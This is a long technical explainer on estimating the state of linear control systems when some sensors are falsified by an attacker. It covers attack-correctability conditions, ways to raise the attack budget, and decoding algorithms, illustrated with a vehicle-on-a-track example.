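The count can fail badly when an eigenvalue has two or more independent eigenvectors. For example, suppose an object is at rest in a plane, so A = I, and five sensors measure it with the rows [1,0], [0,1], [1,1], [1,-1] and [1,2]. No two rows are multiples of each other, so any two sensors determine both coordinates. The system therefore stays observable after losing any three sensors, which means d = 4 and one attack is correctable.

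Here every nonzero vector is an eigenvector for the eigenvalue 1. The sensor [1,0] reads zero for (0,1), the sensor [1,1] reads zero for (1,-1), and each of the others also reads zero for some nonzero vector. So no sensor observes the eigenvalue on its own, the count is 0, and the test can't certify that the system is observable even when no sensor is attacked.

The count fails in the same way whenever an eigenvalue has geometric multiplicity above 1 and each sensor reports a single number, because one row always gives zero for some nonzero vector in a space of two or more dimensions. The test can then succeed only with sensors that report several numbers, such as a receiver that gives both coordinates. Mao and colleagues allow such sensors in their model. With single-number sensors, a failed count at such an eigenvalue doesn't settle whether the system meets the condition, so the engineer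 needs another method.

Splitting the state by eigenvalue confines the difficulty to the eigenvalues that cause it. Each eigenvalue has its own part of the state space, called its generalised eigenspace, and Mao and colleagues show that the system is k-sparse observable if and only if the subsystem on each of these parts is. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) restates this decomposition and notes that the fast recovery method built on it applies only when the plant is 2q-sparse observable.

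An example of theirs has four states, four sensors and at most one attacker-controlled sensor, and its three eigenvalues give three different outcomes:

| Eigenvalue | Independent eigenvectors | Sensors | Result for q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | only sensors 1 and 4 respond | this part of the state is not recoverable |
| 2 | 1 | all four respond | recoverable by majority vote |
| 1 | 2 | any two sensors determine this part | recoverable, but no sensor can do it alone |

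The system fails the condition because of the eigenvalue 3, but three of the four state coordinates, in a basis matched to the eigenvalues, can still be recovered. The direct procedure would not show this, because it tests only whether the whole system meets the condition.

To handle repeated eigenvalues exactly, Zhang and colleagues look for the largest group of sensors that all read zero for the same eigenvector. If that group has m of the p sensors, removing the other p - m destroys observability, and no smaller removal does. If an eigenvalue has geometric multiplicity g, its eigenvectors span a g-dimensional space. The rows of such a group, restricted to that space, have rank at most g - 1, so g - 1 well-chosen sensors determine the whole group.

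The algorithm builds groups from such choices. It starts with no sensors, adds one that raises the rank, and then adds every other sensor whose row depends linearly on the rows already in the group. It repeats these steps until the rank reaches g - 1. It tries every choice of which rank-raising sensor to add, and keeps the largest group. For the five sensors in the plane, g = 2 and each group contains one sensor, because no two rows are multiples of each other. So d = 5 - 1 = 4, as before.

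Mao and colleagues give a similar system in which three sensors measure one coordinate and three measure the other. Its largest group has three sensors, so d = 3 and one attack is again correctable, although no single sensor observes the eigenvalue.

If no eigenvalue has geometric multiplicity above g, the running time is at most proportional to g²p^(g+1)n + pn³, which is polynomial in the number of sensors and states for a fixed g. With 35 sensors, the check starts from at most 595 pairs of sensors per eigenvalue when g = 3, and at most 52,360 sets of four when g = 5. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the difficulty comes from growing geometric multiplicity, not from the size of the plant. They expect multiplicities to stay small in most engineering systems, partly because large random symmetric matrices almost never have repeated eigenvalues. However, engineers often build plants from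 identical parts, which leads to repeated eigenvalues. For example, three copies of the vehicle on separate tracks give the eigenvalue 1 a geometric multiplicity of 3.

The fastest recent results come from *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, which studies mobile radio networks. It uses the same reduction to eigenvectors, and the computation for each eigenvalue grows as p^(g-1). For a simulated network with 503 measurement channels, the program found in 183 seconds that the system could tolerate 125 corrupted channels. Deleting channels set by set would have taken about 10^149 tests. The two methods agreed on the 18 smaller configurations where set-by-set deletion could finish.

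The program falls back on the direct procedure for one type of network, a chain whose matrix has a single eigenvalue and only one eigenvector direction. In principle this is unnecessary, because the track's matrix has the same structure, and counting the sensors that respond to its one eigenvector gives the exact answer. In practice, rounding can make the computed eigenvectors of such matrices unreliable.

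Rounding can also make the direct procedure give a wrong answer. While testing whether the readings determine one particular quantity instead of the whole state, Al-Eryani, who wrote the radio study, found that a common rule for treating tiny numbers as zero could never take effect. With that rule, the procedure would have given a budget of 3 instead of the correct 2. Al-Eryani noticed the error only because a second method, based on eigenvectors, gave a different answer. Running both methods on a small version of the plant is an easy precaution.

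### When only the zero pattern is known

Early in a design, an engineer may know which variables influence which others but not by how much. Zhang and colleagues also study this case, where the positions of the zeros in A and C are fixed and every other entry may take any value. They call the system structurally observable if some choice of those values makes it observable. If one choice does, almost every choice does.

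Structural observability has two requirements. Every state variable must influence some sensor, directly or through other variables, and the pattern of A and C stacked must allow rank n. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding the fewest sensors whose removal breaks either requirement is NP-hard in general. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if the highest rank that the pattern of A allows is within a fixed amount of n.

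This shortfall is zero when every variable influences its own next value, as on the track. Only the first requirement can then fail. To check it, we divide the variables into groups whose members all influence one another, find the groups that influence no other group, and count the sensors that measure each of those groups. The smallest count is the structural value of d. On the track, velocity influences position, but position influences no other variable. Three sensors measure position, so the structural value is 3, which equals the exact value.

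The structural value is never lower than the true d. If it is 2q or less, no choice of numbers for the nonzero entries will make the plant 2q-sparse observable. A higher value doesn't guarantee that the plant is 2q-sparse observable, because particular numbers can cancel. On the power grid, for example, the zero pattern shows that the angles affect the power readings, but not that their effects cancel when every angle shifts by the same amount.

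Such cancellations are rare in random systems. Zhang and colleagues generated 40 random networks at each of several sizes from 20 to 120 nodes, with sensors on 40 per cent of the nodes, and found that the structural and exact algorithms gave almost the same results. This is weaker evidence about engineered plants, where conservation laws and symmetries make cancellations common.

The structural problem is easy if the state doesn't change or the engineer has only one time step of readings. For a single step, d is the smallest number of nonzero entries in Cx over all nonzero x. Computing this number for a given matrix is NP-hard. *Generic Cospark of a Matrix Can Be Computed in Polynomial Time* (Zhong and Zhao, 2017) gives a fast algorithm for the case where only the zero pattern of C is known. It finds the value that almost every matrix with that pattern has.

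The algorithm takes the n state variables one at a time. For each variable, it collects the sensors that do not measure that variable, then adds others as long as the pattern keeps the rank below n. The largest collection is the largest set of sensors that can all read zero for the same nonzero state, so d is p minus its size.

### An order of tests

It is sensible to start with the cheap tests that can rule a budget out, and to leave the direct procedure for the end:

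1. Check that 2q is less than p and that the system is observable with all its sensors.
2. Delete each sensor on its own. This takes p rank computations, and any failure means that the budget is 0. The power grid fails here.
3. Compute the structural value of d if the pattern of A allows rank n or nearly so. A value of 2q or less rules the budget out.
4. Find the eigenvalues of A. For each one with a single eigenvector direction, count the sensors that respond to it. A count of 2q or less is a definite "no".
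5. For each eigenvalue with several independent eigenvectors, use the algorithm of Zhang and colleagues to find the largest group of sensors that read zero together. The budget holds if more than 2q sensors always remain outside the group.
6. Delete sensors set by set if the plant is small, if the computed eigenvectors are unreliable, or if an eigenvalue has too many independent eigenvectors for step 5.

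A system can meet the condition even when a stacked observability matrix is close to losing rank, so the engineer should also compute how close it is before relying on noisy sensors.

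## What to do when the condition fails

The vehicle on the track can tolerate one corrupted sensor. If it must tolerate two, its engineer can add sensors, protect some of the existing ones, change how the vehicle moves, or estimate only part of the state.

### Adding sensors

Two vehicles with the same velocity at different positions produce different readings only at their position sensors. The security index d, the smallest number of sensors that respond to a nonzero change of state, therefore equals the number of position sensors.

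| Sensors on the vehicle | d | Largest q |
|---|---|---|
| 3 position, 2 velocity | 3 | 1 |
| 3 position, 100 velocity | 3 | 1 |
| 4 position, 2 velocity | 4 | 1 |
| 5 position, 2 velocity | 5 | 2 |
| 5 position, no velocity | 5 | 2 |

Velocity sensors never raise the budget, so replacing the two velocity sensors with position sensors raises it as much as adding two position sensors would. A fourth position sensor leaves the budget at 1, but it lets the engineer detect an attack on three sensors instead of two, and correct one attack even after a position sensor is known to have failed.

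The engineer should look for the smallest set of sensors whose loss destroys observability, where d is the number of sensors in that set. Without them, some nonzero states produce no reading at any remaining sensor. A new sensor can raise d only if it responds to all of those states, and if there are several such sets of size d, it must do this for every one. Each new sensor raises d by at most 1, so correcting one more attack takes at least two new sensors when d is odd and at least one when d is even. On the 14-node power grid, where d is 1, the engineer needs at least two more sensors that respond when every angle shifts by the same amount.

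When all n eigenvalues of A are different, Chong and Kuijper write the state in eigenvector coordinates, so that each column of C corresponds to one eigenvector. The columns with the fewest nonzero entries determine d, so a new sensor can raise d only if its row has a nonzero entry in every one of them.

### Protecting sensors

If the engineer can guarantee that no attacker falsifies certain sensors, any candidate state must match those sensors' readings. Two states can then be confused only if the protected sensors would give the same readings for both. Under the revised rank condition, q attacks are correctable if and only if the system stays observable after removing any 2q unprotected sensors, or all of them if there are fewer than 2q.

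One protected position sensor on the track determines the whole state, so the state can be recovered even if the attacker corrupts all four other sensors. If a velocity sensor is protected instead, recovery still tolerates only one corrupted sensor, because velocity readings do not depend on position.

The vehicle then depends on the protected position sensor. If that sensor breaks down, only two position sensors remain, and the vehicle can no longer correct even one attack. Protection is also hard to guarantee. *Security Index from Input/Output Data* (Shinohara, Johansson and Sandberg, 2025) mentions encryption, authentication and better physical security, but the first two protect only the link, not the sensor. In a simulated ground vehicle that Shoukry and Tabuada studied, a GPS receiver measures position and two motor encoders measure forward speed. The attacker may corrupt the encoders,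 but an attack on any other sensor would break the rank condition. The design therefore relies on the GPS receiver, which an attacker can mislead by imitating satellite signals without touching the vehicle.

Choosing which sensors to protect can be hard in a large system. Mitra, Ghawash and colleagues (2020), in *On the Impacts of Redundancy, Diversity, and Trust*, study networks whose nodes estimate the state by exchanging messages. They prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether protecting a given number of nodes makes the network as robust as required. In the networks they construct for the proof, some nodes measure the state and others only listen. A listener that does not hear every measuring node must hear at least one protected node. The designer must therefore choose a few measuring nodes that together reach all the listeners, which is the NP-complete set cover problem. Mitra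 and colleagues also propose a greedy method, which repeatedly protects the node that adds the most nodes to the set able to recover the state. It finds the smallest protected set on simple networks such as rings and stars, but they prove no guarantee for general networks.

Another way to set priorities is to compute a security index for each component. Shinohara and colleagues define this index as the smallest number of sensors and actuators an attacker must control to carry out a perfectly undetectable attack involving that component. The index is infinite if no such attack exists. An attack is perfectly undetectable if, from the same starting state, the readings are exactly what they would have been without it. Falsifying sensors alone always changes the readings, so a perfectly undetectable attack must move the plant through an actuator and hide the movement at the sensors.

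On the track, all five sensors respond when an attacker uses the motor to push the vehicle, so the motor's index is 6. Protecting one velocity sensor makes this index infinite but gives no extra protection against false position readings. An engineer mainly worried about false readings should therefore choose which sensors to protect by recomputing d with those sensors protected.

Shinohara and colleagues show how to compute their index without knowing A, B or C, using commands and readings recorded when there was no attack. The commands must vary enough. For the track, the recording must contain six linearly independent stretches of six commands, which takes at least 11 steps. Computing the index from such data is still NP-hard.

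### Sensors that fall together

The attack budget counts sensors, which makes sense if an attacker has to break into each one separately. But one piece of malware may compromise every sensor with the same firmware, and whoever controls a network link may compromise every sensor that shares it. In such cases the engineer should count groups of sensors that an attacker can compromise together. An estimator can recover the state despite an attack on any q groups if and only if the system stays observable after the removal of any 2q groups. The proof is the same as for single sensors.

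If all three position sensors on the track come from one supplier, a flaw in that supplier's firmware could let an attacker control all of them, and the vehicle could not recover its true position. Using five position sensors from that supplier would not help. Suppose instead that one supplier makes sensors 1 and 4, another makes 2 and 5, and a third makes 3. Each supplier provides one position sensor, so removing any two suppliers leaves a position sensor in place. The vehicle can therefore correct an attack on all the sensors from one supplier, even if that means two corrupted sensors.

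Groups can also overlap, for instance when two sensors share a supplier and one of them shares a radio link with a third. The engineer can then list every set of sensors that an attacker might control. Recovery is possible whichever set the attacker controls if and only if the system stays observable after any two sets on the list are removed together. The condition removes two sets because one may be corrupted under the true explanation of the data and the other under a false one.

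Mitra and colleagues apply the idea to an attacker who can breach only one type of node but can control every node of that type. A node that hears from three types can still find a reliable value. It sorts the values it receives and discards them from the top until it reaches one sent by a different type of node than the highest. It does the same from the bottom and averages the rest.

Suppose five sensors of type X report 15 metres and one each of types Y and Z report 10. A majority vote gives 15. The filter discards all five X values from the top and one value from the bottom, which leaves 10. This is correct if the attacker controls type X. If the attacker controls type Y or Z instead, the X sensors and the remaining sensor are all honest and would report the same position, so these readings can't occur.

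The filter also withstands an attacker who creates many fake copies of a node, provided the copies have the same recognisable type as the original. But buying, maintaining and testing several types of device costs more money than using one. It is also NP-complete to decide whether assigning three types to the nodes of a given network can make it robust enough.

### Changing the dynamics

Feedback can make the existing sensors more informative. Fawzi and colleagues consider a plant with a local controller wired to its sensors and a remote supervisor that receives the readings over vulnerable wireless links. The local controller applies the command u = Kx, where K is a row of n weights. This changes the plant's dynamics from A to A + BK, where the column B describes how the command affects the state.

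Fawzi and colleagues assume that the pair (A, B) is controllable, meaning that suitable commands can steer the plant to any state. They prove that the engineer can then choose K so that the supervisor can correct ⌈p/2 - 1⌉ attacks, the largest number possible with p sensors. The choice hardly limits performance, because the eigenvalues of A + BK, which determine how quickly the plant settles, may take almost any values. (They must have different absolute values and avoid a finite set of exceptions.)

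The proof relies on the fact that each eigenvalue fixes its eigenvector. If v is an eigenvector of A + BK with eigenvalue λ, then

(λI - A)v = BKv.

Since Kv is a single number, v must be a multiple of (λI - A)⁻¹B whenever the inverse exists. Sensor i responds to v unless c_i(λI - A)⁻¹B, a ratio of two polynomials in λ, is zero. If the row c_i is nonzero, controllability ensures that this ratio isn't zero for every λ, so it is zero for only finitely many values. If the engineer avoids these values for every sensor, all p sensors respond to every eigenvector, and d = p.

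On the track, suppose the motor adds u to the velocity at each step, so B = (0,1), and the local controller uses K = (-0.3, -1.1). Then

A + BK = [[1,1],[-0.3,-0.1]],

with eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.4 and eigenvectors (1,-0.5) and (1,-0.6). Both entries of each eigenvector are nonzero, so all five sensors respond to both. The index rises from 3 to 5 and the budget from 1 to 2.

The supervisor can now work out position from velocity sensors because the next velocity is -0.3 times the current position minus 0.1 times the current velocity. A vehicle that starts at 10 metres with a velocity of 2 has a velocity of -3.2 one step later, and the supervisor can calculate the starting position from these two velocity readings. An error of 0.01 in the second reading shifts the result by only about 3 centimetres, compared with 10 metres on the very slightly sloping track.

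However, the local controller needs uncorrupted access to the state. If it computed its commands from the same falsified readings that the supervisor receives, the budget would stay at 1. Two explanations of those readings would then involve the same commands, whose effects cancel when the explanations are compared, so the original A and C would still determine what is correctable. The method therefore protects against attacks on the links to the supervisor, but not against attacks on the sensors themselves. If the local controller can send messages that the attacker can't forge, it can send the supervisor the state, and the engineer doesn't need to change the dynamics.

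### Recovering only part of the state

Some tasks need only certain linear combinations of the state x, such as the velocity. These form the vector Hx, where each row of H contains the weights for one combination. If two states can each explain the readings with at most q corrupted sensors, then at most 2q sensors respond to their difference z. Hx is therefore recoverable if and only if Hz = 0 for every z to which at most 2q sensors respond.

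With two corrupted sensors on the track, the velocity meets this condition. All five sensors respond to any difference in velocity, so two states can be confused only if they have the same velocity and different positions. Each sensor gives its own estimate of the velocity (for a position sensor, the change between two readings), and the majority value is correct because three of the five sensors are honest. The position remains uncertain. Mao and colleagues use an eigenvalue decomposition to find recoverable parts of this kind in larger systems.

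### Controlling the plant without knowing its state

A controller may be able to keep a plant safe even when several states fit the readings. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (Tan, Ong and colleagues, 2024) calls these the plausible states and shows that there are finitely many of them if the system stays observable after losing any q of its p sensors. This is because each set of p - q sensors that might all be honest determines at most one state, and there are finitely many such sets. If the system doesn't stay observable, some attacks leave infinitely many plausible states.

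The track stays observable after losing any two sensors. Suppose the vehicle stands still at 0, and an attacker who can corrupt up to two sensors makes sensor 1 report 5 and sensor 2 report 9. The positions 0, 5 and 9 are then all plausible, each with zero velocity.

Tan and colleagues call a state x safe if Hx + b ≥ 0, where Hx + b is the margin left before the state breaks the limit. They assume that from any state some command can keep the next margin at or above a fixed fraction of the current one. With a speed limit of 10, a current speed of 8 and a fraction of one half, the next speed may be at most 9. They prove that a controller can enforce the limit if p > 2q, the system stays observable after losing any q sensors, and Hx is recoverable in the sense above. All the plausible states then have the same margin, and a command has the same effect on the margin in each of them, so a command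 that is safe for one is safe for all.

On the track, a controller can therefore enforce a speed limit despite two corrupted sensors. Keeping the vehicle away from a wall is harder because the plausible positions differ. The controller can brake as if the vehicle were at the plausible position nearest the wall, which is safe but may stop the vehicle much too early. In other plants, one plausible state may require acceleration and another braking, so no single command is safe for both. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* addresses how to find safe commands with less computation, and *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) applies the idea of plausible states to nonlinear plants.

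Driving the state to a chosen value usually requires as much information as recovering it. The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues that fast enough control implies correctability applies to a controller that sees only the possibly falsified readings. "Fast enough" means that, for every starting state and every attack on q sensors,

‖x(t)‖ ≤ κα^t‖x(0)‖.

Here ‖x‖ is the length of the vector x, κ is a positive constant, and α is at least 0, less than 1 and smaller than the absolute value of every eigenvalue of A.

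The track shows how the proof works. When sensors 1 and 2 report 5 at every step and the other three report 0, the vehicle may be at rest at 0 or at 5. Suppose the controller is meant to bring it to 0. If the vehicle is already there, the bound requires it to stay, so the controller must leave the motor off. If the vehicle is at 5, the controller receives the same readings and again leaves the motor off, so the vehicle never reaches 0. Both eigenvalues of the track's A are 1, so the theorem rules out any such guarantee against two corrupted sensors, however slow the required decay.

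Where the theorem applies, an engineer can design a decoder first and then feed its estimate into an ordinary state-feedback controller without losing resilience. Fawzi and colleagues call this the separation of estimation and control.

Fawzi and colleagues show the limit of the theorem with the plant A = 0.5I and B = C = I, in which each state variable has a single sensor and halves at every step without control. The state therefore decays to zero with no control input, even if every sensor is corrupted. But no decoder can correct an attack on even one sensor, because no other sensor measures the same variable. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires a decay rate faster than 0.5, the rate without control.

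## Computing the state from corrupted readings

When a plant meets the rank condition, computing its state still requires a decoder. Decoders differ in how much computation they take and in whether they succeed on every plant that meets the condition.

### Searching for the fewest corrupted sensors

Each candidate starting state determines what every sensor should report throughout the window. For each candidate, the most direct decoder counts the sensors whose readings differ from these expected values at one or more steps, then returns the candidate with the smallest count.

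The decoder chooses the state that conflicts with the fewest sensors, which corresponds to choosing the closest codeword in coding theory. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this decoder corrects q attacks whenever any decoder can. If at most q sensors are corrupted, the true state conflicts with at most q sensors. The decoder could return a false state only if that state also conflicted with at most q sensors, and then no decoder could determine which of the two states was true.

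There are infinitely many states but only finitely many sets of sensors, so a program searches the sets. An and Yang (2020), in *Fast state estimation under sensor attacks*, write the search as a loop. The program leaves out q sensors and fits a state to the remaining readings by least squares (making the sum of squared differences as small as possible). If the fit is good enough, which without noise means exact, the program stops. If not, it leaves out a different set.

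If the plant is 2q-sparse observable, the program can stop at the first exact fit. At least p - 2q of the p - q sensors it kept are uncorrupted, and their readings alone determine the state, so a state that fits the readings of all the kept sensors must be the true one.

Suppose the vehicle on the track starts at 10 metres with a velocity of 2, and sensor 1 reports 15 and 17 instead of 10 and 12. If the program leaves out sensor 2, sensors 1 and 3 still disagree, so no state fits the remaining readings exactly. If it leaves out sensor 1, the other four agree on the correct state. With q = 1, there are five sets to try.

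With 35 sensors, there are 52,360 possible sets of q = 4 sensors and about 4.5 billion sets of q = 17. At 1,000 fits a second, trying every set would take 52 seconds for q = 4 and 52 days for q = 17. The decoder must repeat this search, which is NP-hard in general, for every new window.

An and Yang shorten the search by sorting sensors into types. Two sensors have the same type if an invertible matrix converts the honest readings of one into those of the other. The three position sensors on the track form one type and the two velocity sensors another. If the position sensors disagree and q = 1, the corrupted sensor must be one of the three, so the program can skip the two sets that leave out a velocity sensor. Sensors of the same type can measure different quantities. In An and Yang's model of a Boeing 747, the sensors for pitch rate, airspeed, angle of attack and pitch angle all have the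 same type, because each can determine the whole state by itself.

### Minimising a sum instead of a count

The count is hard to minimise because it jumps whenever a sensor starts or stops matching the prediction. Fawzi and colleagues replace it with a sum of sizes, following the method that Candes and Tao used to decode messages. Let Y_i be the list of T readings from sensor i, and let O_i be that sensor's rows in the stacked observability matrix. The decoder returns the x that minimises

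‖Y_1 - O_1 x‖ + ‖Y_2 - O_2 x‖ + ... + ‖Y_p - O_p x‖.

Each term is the norm of one sensor's error vector, so the sum treats all the readings from a sensor as a group. The sum is convex in x, so any local minimum is global, and standard software can find one quickly.

The price is a stricter condition. Fawzi and colleagues prove that this decoder corrects q attacks if and only if, for every nonzero z and every set K of q sensors,

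(sum of ‖O_i z‖ over the sensors in K) < (sum of ‖O_i z‖ over all other sensors).

This is a version of the null-space property from compressed sensing. To see why it is necessary, suppose it fails for some z and K. Let the true state be 0, and let the attacker make the sensors in K report what they would report at z. The error at z is then the right-hand sum, and the error at the true state is the left-hand sum, which is at least as large. The decoder is therefore not guaranteed to return the true state.

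The condition is also sufficient. By the triangle inequality, moving x away from the true state by z lowers the corrupted sensors' terms by at most the left-hand sum. The honest sensors' terms start at zero and rise by the right-hand sum. If the right-hand sum is larger for every nonzero z, any move away from the true state increases the total.

The rank condition depends only on how many sensors respond to z, while the null-space condition also depends on how strongly they respond. The null-space condition implies the rank condition, because if at most 2q sensors respond, the q strongest responses make up at least half of the total, which violates the null-space condition.

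On the track, a window of two steps meets the null-space condition for q = 1. Let z = (a, b), where a is the difference in position and b is the difference in velocity. The response has length P = √(a² + (a+b)²) at each position sensor and V = √2|b| at each velocity sensor. The condition requires P < 2P + 2V if K is a position sensor and V < 3P + V if K is a velocity sensor. Both inequalities hold because P is positive for every nonzero z, so the convex decoder corrects any attack on one sensor.

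It can fail on a plant that the exhaustive search handles. Suppose three sensors measure one constant unknown x with gains of 10, 1 and 1, so that honest sensors would report 10, 1 and 1 when x = 1. All three respond to any change in x, so the rank condition allows one attack. If the attacker makes the first sensor report 0, the convex decoder minimises

|0 - 10x| + |1 - x| + |1 - x|.

This sum has its minimum at x = 0, where it is 2, and it is 10 at x = 1. The exhaustive search returns the correct value of 1, because x = 1 requires one corrupted sensor and x = 0 requires two. The convex decoder fails because the first sensor's response is five times as large as the other two sensors' combined response.

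Dividing the first sensor's readings by 10 fixes this case. The sum becomes |0 - x| + 2|1 - x|, which is smallest at x = 1. But with several unknowns, the direction of z determines which sensors respond most strongly, and sometimes no rescaling works.

Suppose an object is at rest in a plane and eight sensors each measure its position along a different direction, with the directions spaced 22.5 degrees apart. Any displacement changes at least seven of the readings, so d = 7 and the exhaustive search corrects three attacks. A displacement of one metre at right angles to one of the directions changes the readings by 0, 0.38, 0.71, 0.92, 1, 0.92, 0.71 and 0.38 metres. The three largest changes add up to 2.85 metres and the other five to 2.18, so the convex decoder can't guarantee recovery from three attacks.

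Rescaling can't help here. If some set of weights satisfied the null-space condition, then by symmetry every cyclic shift of those weights around the sensors would satisfy it too. The condition is linear in the weights, so the average of all the shifts would also satisfy it. But that average gives every sensor the same weight, and equal weights were just shown to fail the condition.

The convex decoder can also match the exhaustive search. In an example by Fawzi and colleagues, each of n sensors measures one state variable, and the plant cyclically shifts the variables' values at every step. Over n steps, the sensors' responses to z contain the same numbers in different orders, so they all have the same length. Any group of fewer than half the sensors therefore accounts for less than half the total length, and the decoder tolerates the largest possible number of corrupted sensors.

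### Tests with random attacks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the convex decoder on a random system with 25 states and 20 sensors. They ran 200 trials for each number of corrupted sensors, choosing the starting state, the set of corrupted sensors and the false readings at random. The false readings were 20 times as large as the state. The decoder recovered the starting state in fewer than 15 steps in every trial with fewer than six corrupted sensors. It needed more steps as the number of corrupted sensors rose.

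In theory, such a system can tolerate nine attacks. Any two sensors provide 28 readings in 14 steps, which is enough to determine 25 unknowns in almost every random system. An exhaustive search could therefore correct nine attacks even in the shorter window, so the window's length does not explain the gap.

The second test used the 14-node power grid, which has 10 states and 35 sensors. The decoder recovered the state within 10 steps in all 200 trials for each attack size up to four sensors, and in more than 90 per cent of trials for up to 12. Fawzi and colleagues exempted the rotor-angle sensor from attack but did not give the decoder this information.

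These success rates don't establish an attack budget, because a random choice of sensors may miss the few sets that matter, and random false readings almost never match the readings of a single false state. On the track, for example, the exhaustive search would pass a random test with two corrupted sensors, although the true budget is one. Two position sensors with unrelated false readings would disagree with each other and with every other sensor, so the true state would remain the simplest explanation. An attacker who knows the plant would make them agree. An engineer can test the worst case by choosing z and K to bring the null-space condition as close to failing as possible, then having the sensors in K report the readings z would produce.

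### Searching with logic

A program can give the same guarantee as the exhaustive search without checking most of the sets. Shoukry, Nuzzo and colleagues (2014) built such a program, Imhotep-SMT, in *Secure State Estimation For Cyber Physical Systems Under Sensor Attacks*. SMT stands for satisfiability modulo theories, a technique that combines a solver for true-or-false variables with one for numerical constraints.

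Each sensor i has a variable b_i, which is 1 if the sensor is corrupted and 0 if it is honest. The program looks for a state x and values of b_i such that at most q of them are 1 and every sensor with b_i = 0 matches the prediction from x. It repeats three steps:

1. The logic solver proposes a set of corrupted sensors that satisfies all the constraints so far.
2. The numerical solver fits a state to the remaining sensors by least squares. If the fit is exact, the program returns that state and stops.
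3. If the fit is not exact, the numerical solver adds a constraint, called a certificate, stating that at least one sensor in some conflicting group is corrupted.

In the simplest version, the conflicting group contains every sensor that the proposal treated as honest, so the certificate rules out little more than the current proposal. Shoukry and colleagues prove that there is always a conflicting group of at most p - 2q + 1 sensors. Any p - 2q sensors determine at most one state, so if they agree with each other but the full group does not, at least one other sensor in the full group must contradict them.

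The program finds a small group by starting with the p - 2q sensors with the smallest errors relative to their gains, then adding sensors with large errors until it finds a conflict. It can then drop the least informative sensors as long as the conflict remains.

For the vehicle whose first sensor reports 15 and 17, the logic solver first proposes that no sensor is corrupted. The best fit to all five sensors gives a position of 11.67 metres and a velocity of 2, with the largest error at sensor 1. Sensors 4, 5 and 2 are consistent, but adding sensor 1 creates a conflict. The program then drops the velocity sensors, which leaves the certificate "sensor 1 or sensor 2 is corrupted". If the solver next proposes that sensor 2 is corrupted, the program finds a conflict between sensors 1 and 3, which gives a second certificate. With q = 1, only the proposal that sensor 1 is corrupted satisfies both.

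Smaller certificates improve the worst-case bound on the number of rounds only for some budgets:

| Budget with 35 sensors | Bound with simple certificates | Bound with small certificates |
|---|---|---|
| q = 4 | 59,536 | 6,724,520 |
| q = 17 | about 17 billion | 595 |

Every small certificate also rules out the current proposal, so the lower of the two bounds applies to the improved program. Both bounds limit the number of rounds, not the time the logic solver spends on each proposal.

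Shoukry and colleagues report that the program ran about ten times faster than alternative techniques in simulation, and that the convex decoder returned wrong states in some of their experiments. In later tests, Tabuada and Shoukry compared the program with the convex decoder, a gradient method and two general-purpose logic solvers, dReal and Z3. One series used 60 sensors, 20 of them under attack, and up to 150 states. Another used 50 states and up to 150 sensors, a third of them under attack. Their run-time axes extend to 200 seconds for the first series and 30 seconds for the second, so some of these solvers might be too slow for a fast plant.

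Another way to get an exact search is to give the problem to a commercial integer-programming solver. The usual formulation requires

‖Y_i - O_i x‖ ≤ M b_i,

where M is a number large enough to make the constraint irrelevant when b_i = 1. Shoukry and colleagues point out that no M is large enough for every attack. Suppose three sensors measure the position of a parked vehicle at 0, the first reports 15, and the engineer has chosen M = 10. The true state violates the first constraint even with b_1 = 1. The solver can satisfy all three constraints only by marking every sensor as corrupted and choosing a position between 5 and 10.

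### Correcting the estimate step by step

Even the convex decoder may be too slow on a small processor. Shoukry and Tabuada estimate the state x and the attack E together in a sequence of simple steps. The program first takes a gradient step on both estimates to reduce the squared mismatch ‖Y - Ox - E‖², where O is the stacked observability matrix. It then keeps the attack estimates for the q sensors where they are largest and sets the others to zero. If this increases the mismatch, the program takes more gradient steps before setting estimates to zero again. The method is called event-triggered because the mismatch determines how many gradient steps the program takes.

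Shoukry and Tabuada remark that the method works whenever the plant is 2q-sparse observable, but their convergence theorem requires a stronger condition. Let Q = [O I] be the matrix that maps the state and the attack to the readings, and let λ be the largest eigenvalue of QᵀQ. For each set of 2q sensors, let M be the matrix formed by the columns of Q for the state and for attacks on those sensors. Let δ be the smallest eigenvalue of MᵀM over all such sets. The theorem requires δ > (4/9)λ, whereas 2q-sparse observability ensures only that δ is positive.

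This requirement is hard to meet. Each attack column of Q has length 1, so δ can't exceed 1, but on the track with two steps, λ is about 10.5 and δ would have to exceed 4.7. Even when p identical sensors measure one constant number, the most favourable scaling gives λ = 2 and δ = 1 - √(2/p) for q = 1. The theorem then applies only if there are more than 162 sensors, whereas a majority vote needs three.

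The theorem gives a sufficient condition, so the method may still work when the condition fails, but it doesn't always. In the example with gains of 10, 1 and 1, the estimate of x settles near 0.01 instead of 1, and the program marks one of the two honest sensors as corrupted.

Shoukry and Tabuada also adapted the method to process readings as they arrive. This version is based on the Luenberger observer, a standard program that predicts the next state from the model and then corrects the prediction using the latest readings. The adapted observer keeps a short window of readings and repeats the gradient and truncation steps after each prediction. In their simulation, a ground vehicle had to drive around a square with 5-metre sides while an attacker falsified its motor encoder readings. The attacks included random noise, a jump followed by a steady drift, and a replay of earlier readings.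 The vehicle completed the square with either version, and the observer was less sensitive to noise because it averaged over more readings.

A speed test used 100 randomly generated systems with 20 states and 25 sensors, up to 12 of them attacked. The batch version and the observer both ran about ten times faster than the convex decoder. Part of the difference may come from software, since the convex decoder ran in a general-purpose package and the other two were written directly in Matlab. The observer took less time per update than the batch version but longer to approach the true state.

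### Running many observers at once

Another approach runs ordinary observers in parallel, each using a different set of sensors. *A Multi-Observer Based Estimation Framework for Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Attacks* (2019) uses one observer for every set of p - q sensors and one for every set of p - 2q. For each larger set, the program finds the greatest difference between its estimate and the estimates from the smaller sets inside it. It then uses the estimate from the larger set for which this difference is smallest.

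At least one larger set contains only honest sensors. Its estimate and those of its smaller sets all converge to the true state, so its disagreement shrinks to zero. The program may choose a different larger set, but that set also contains at least p - 2q honest sensors, so one of its smaller sets gives an estimate that converges to the true state. The larger set's estimate must stay close to that estimate for the disagreement to be small.

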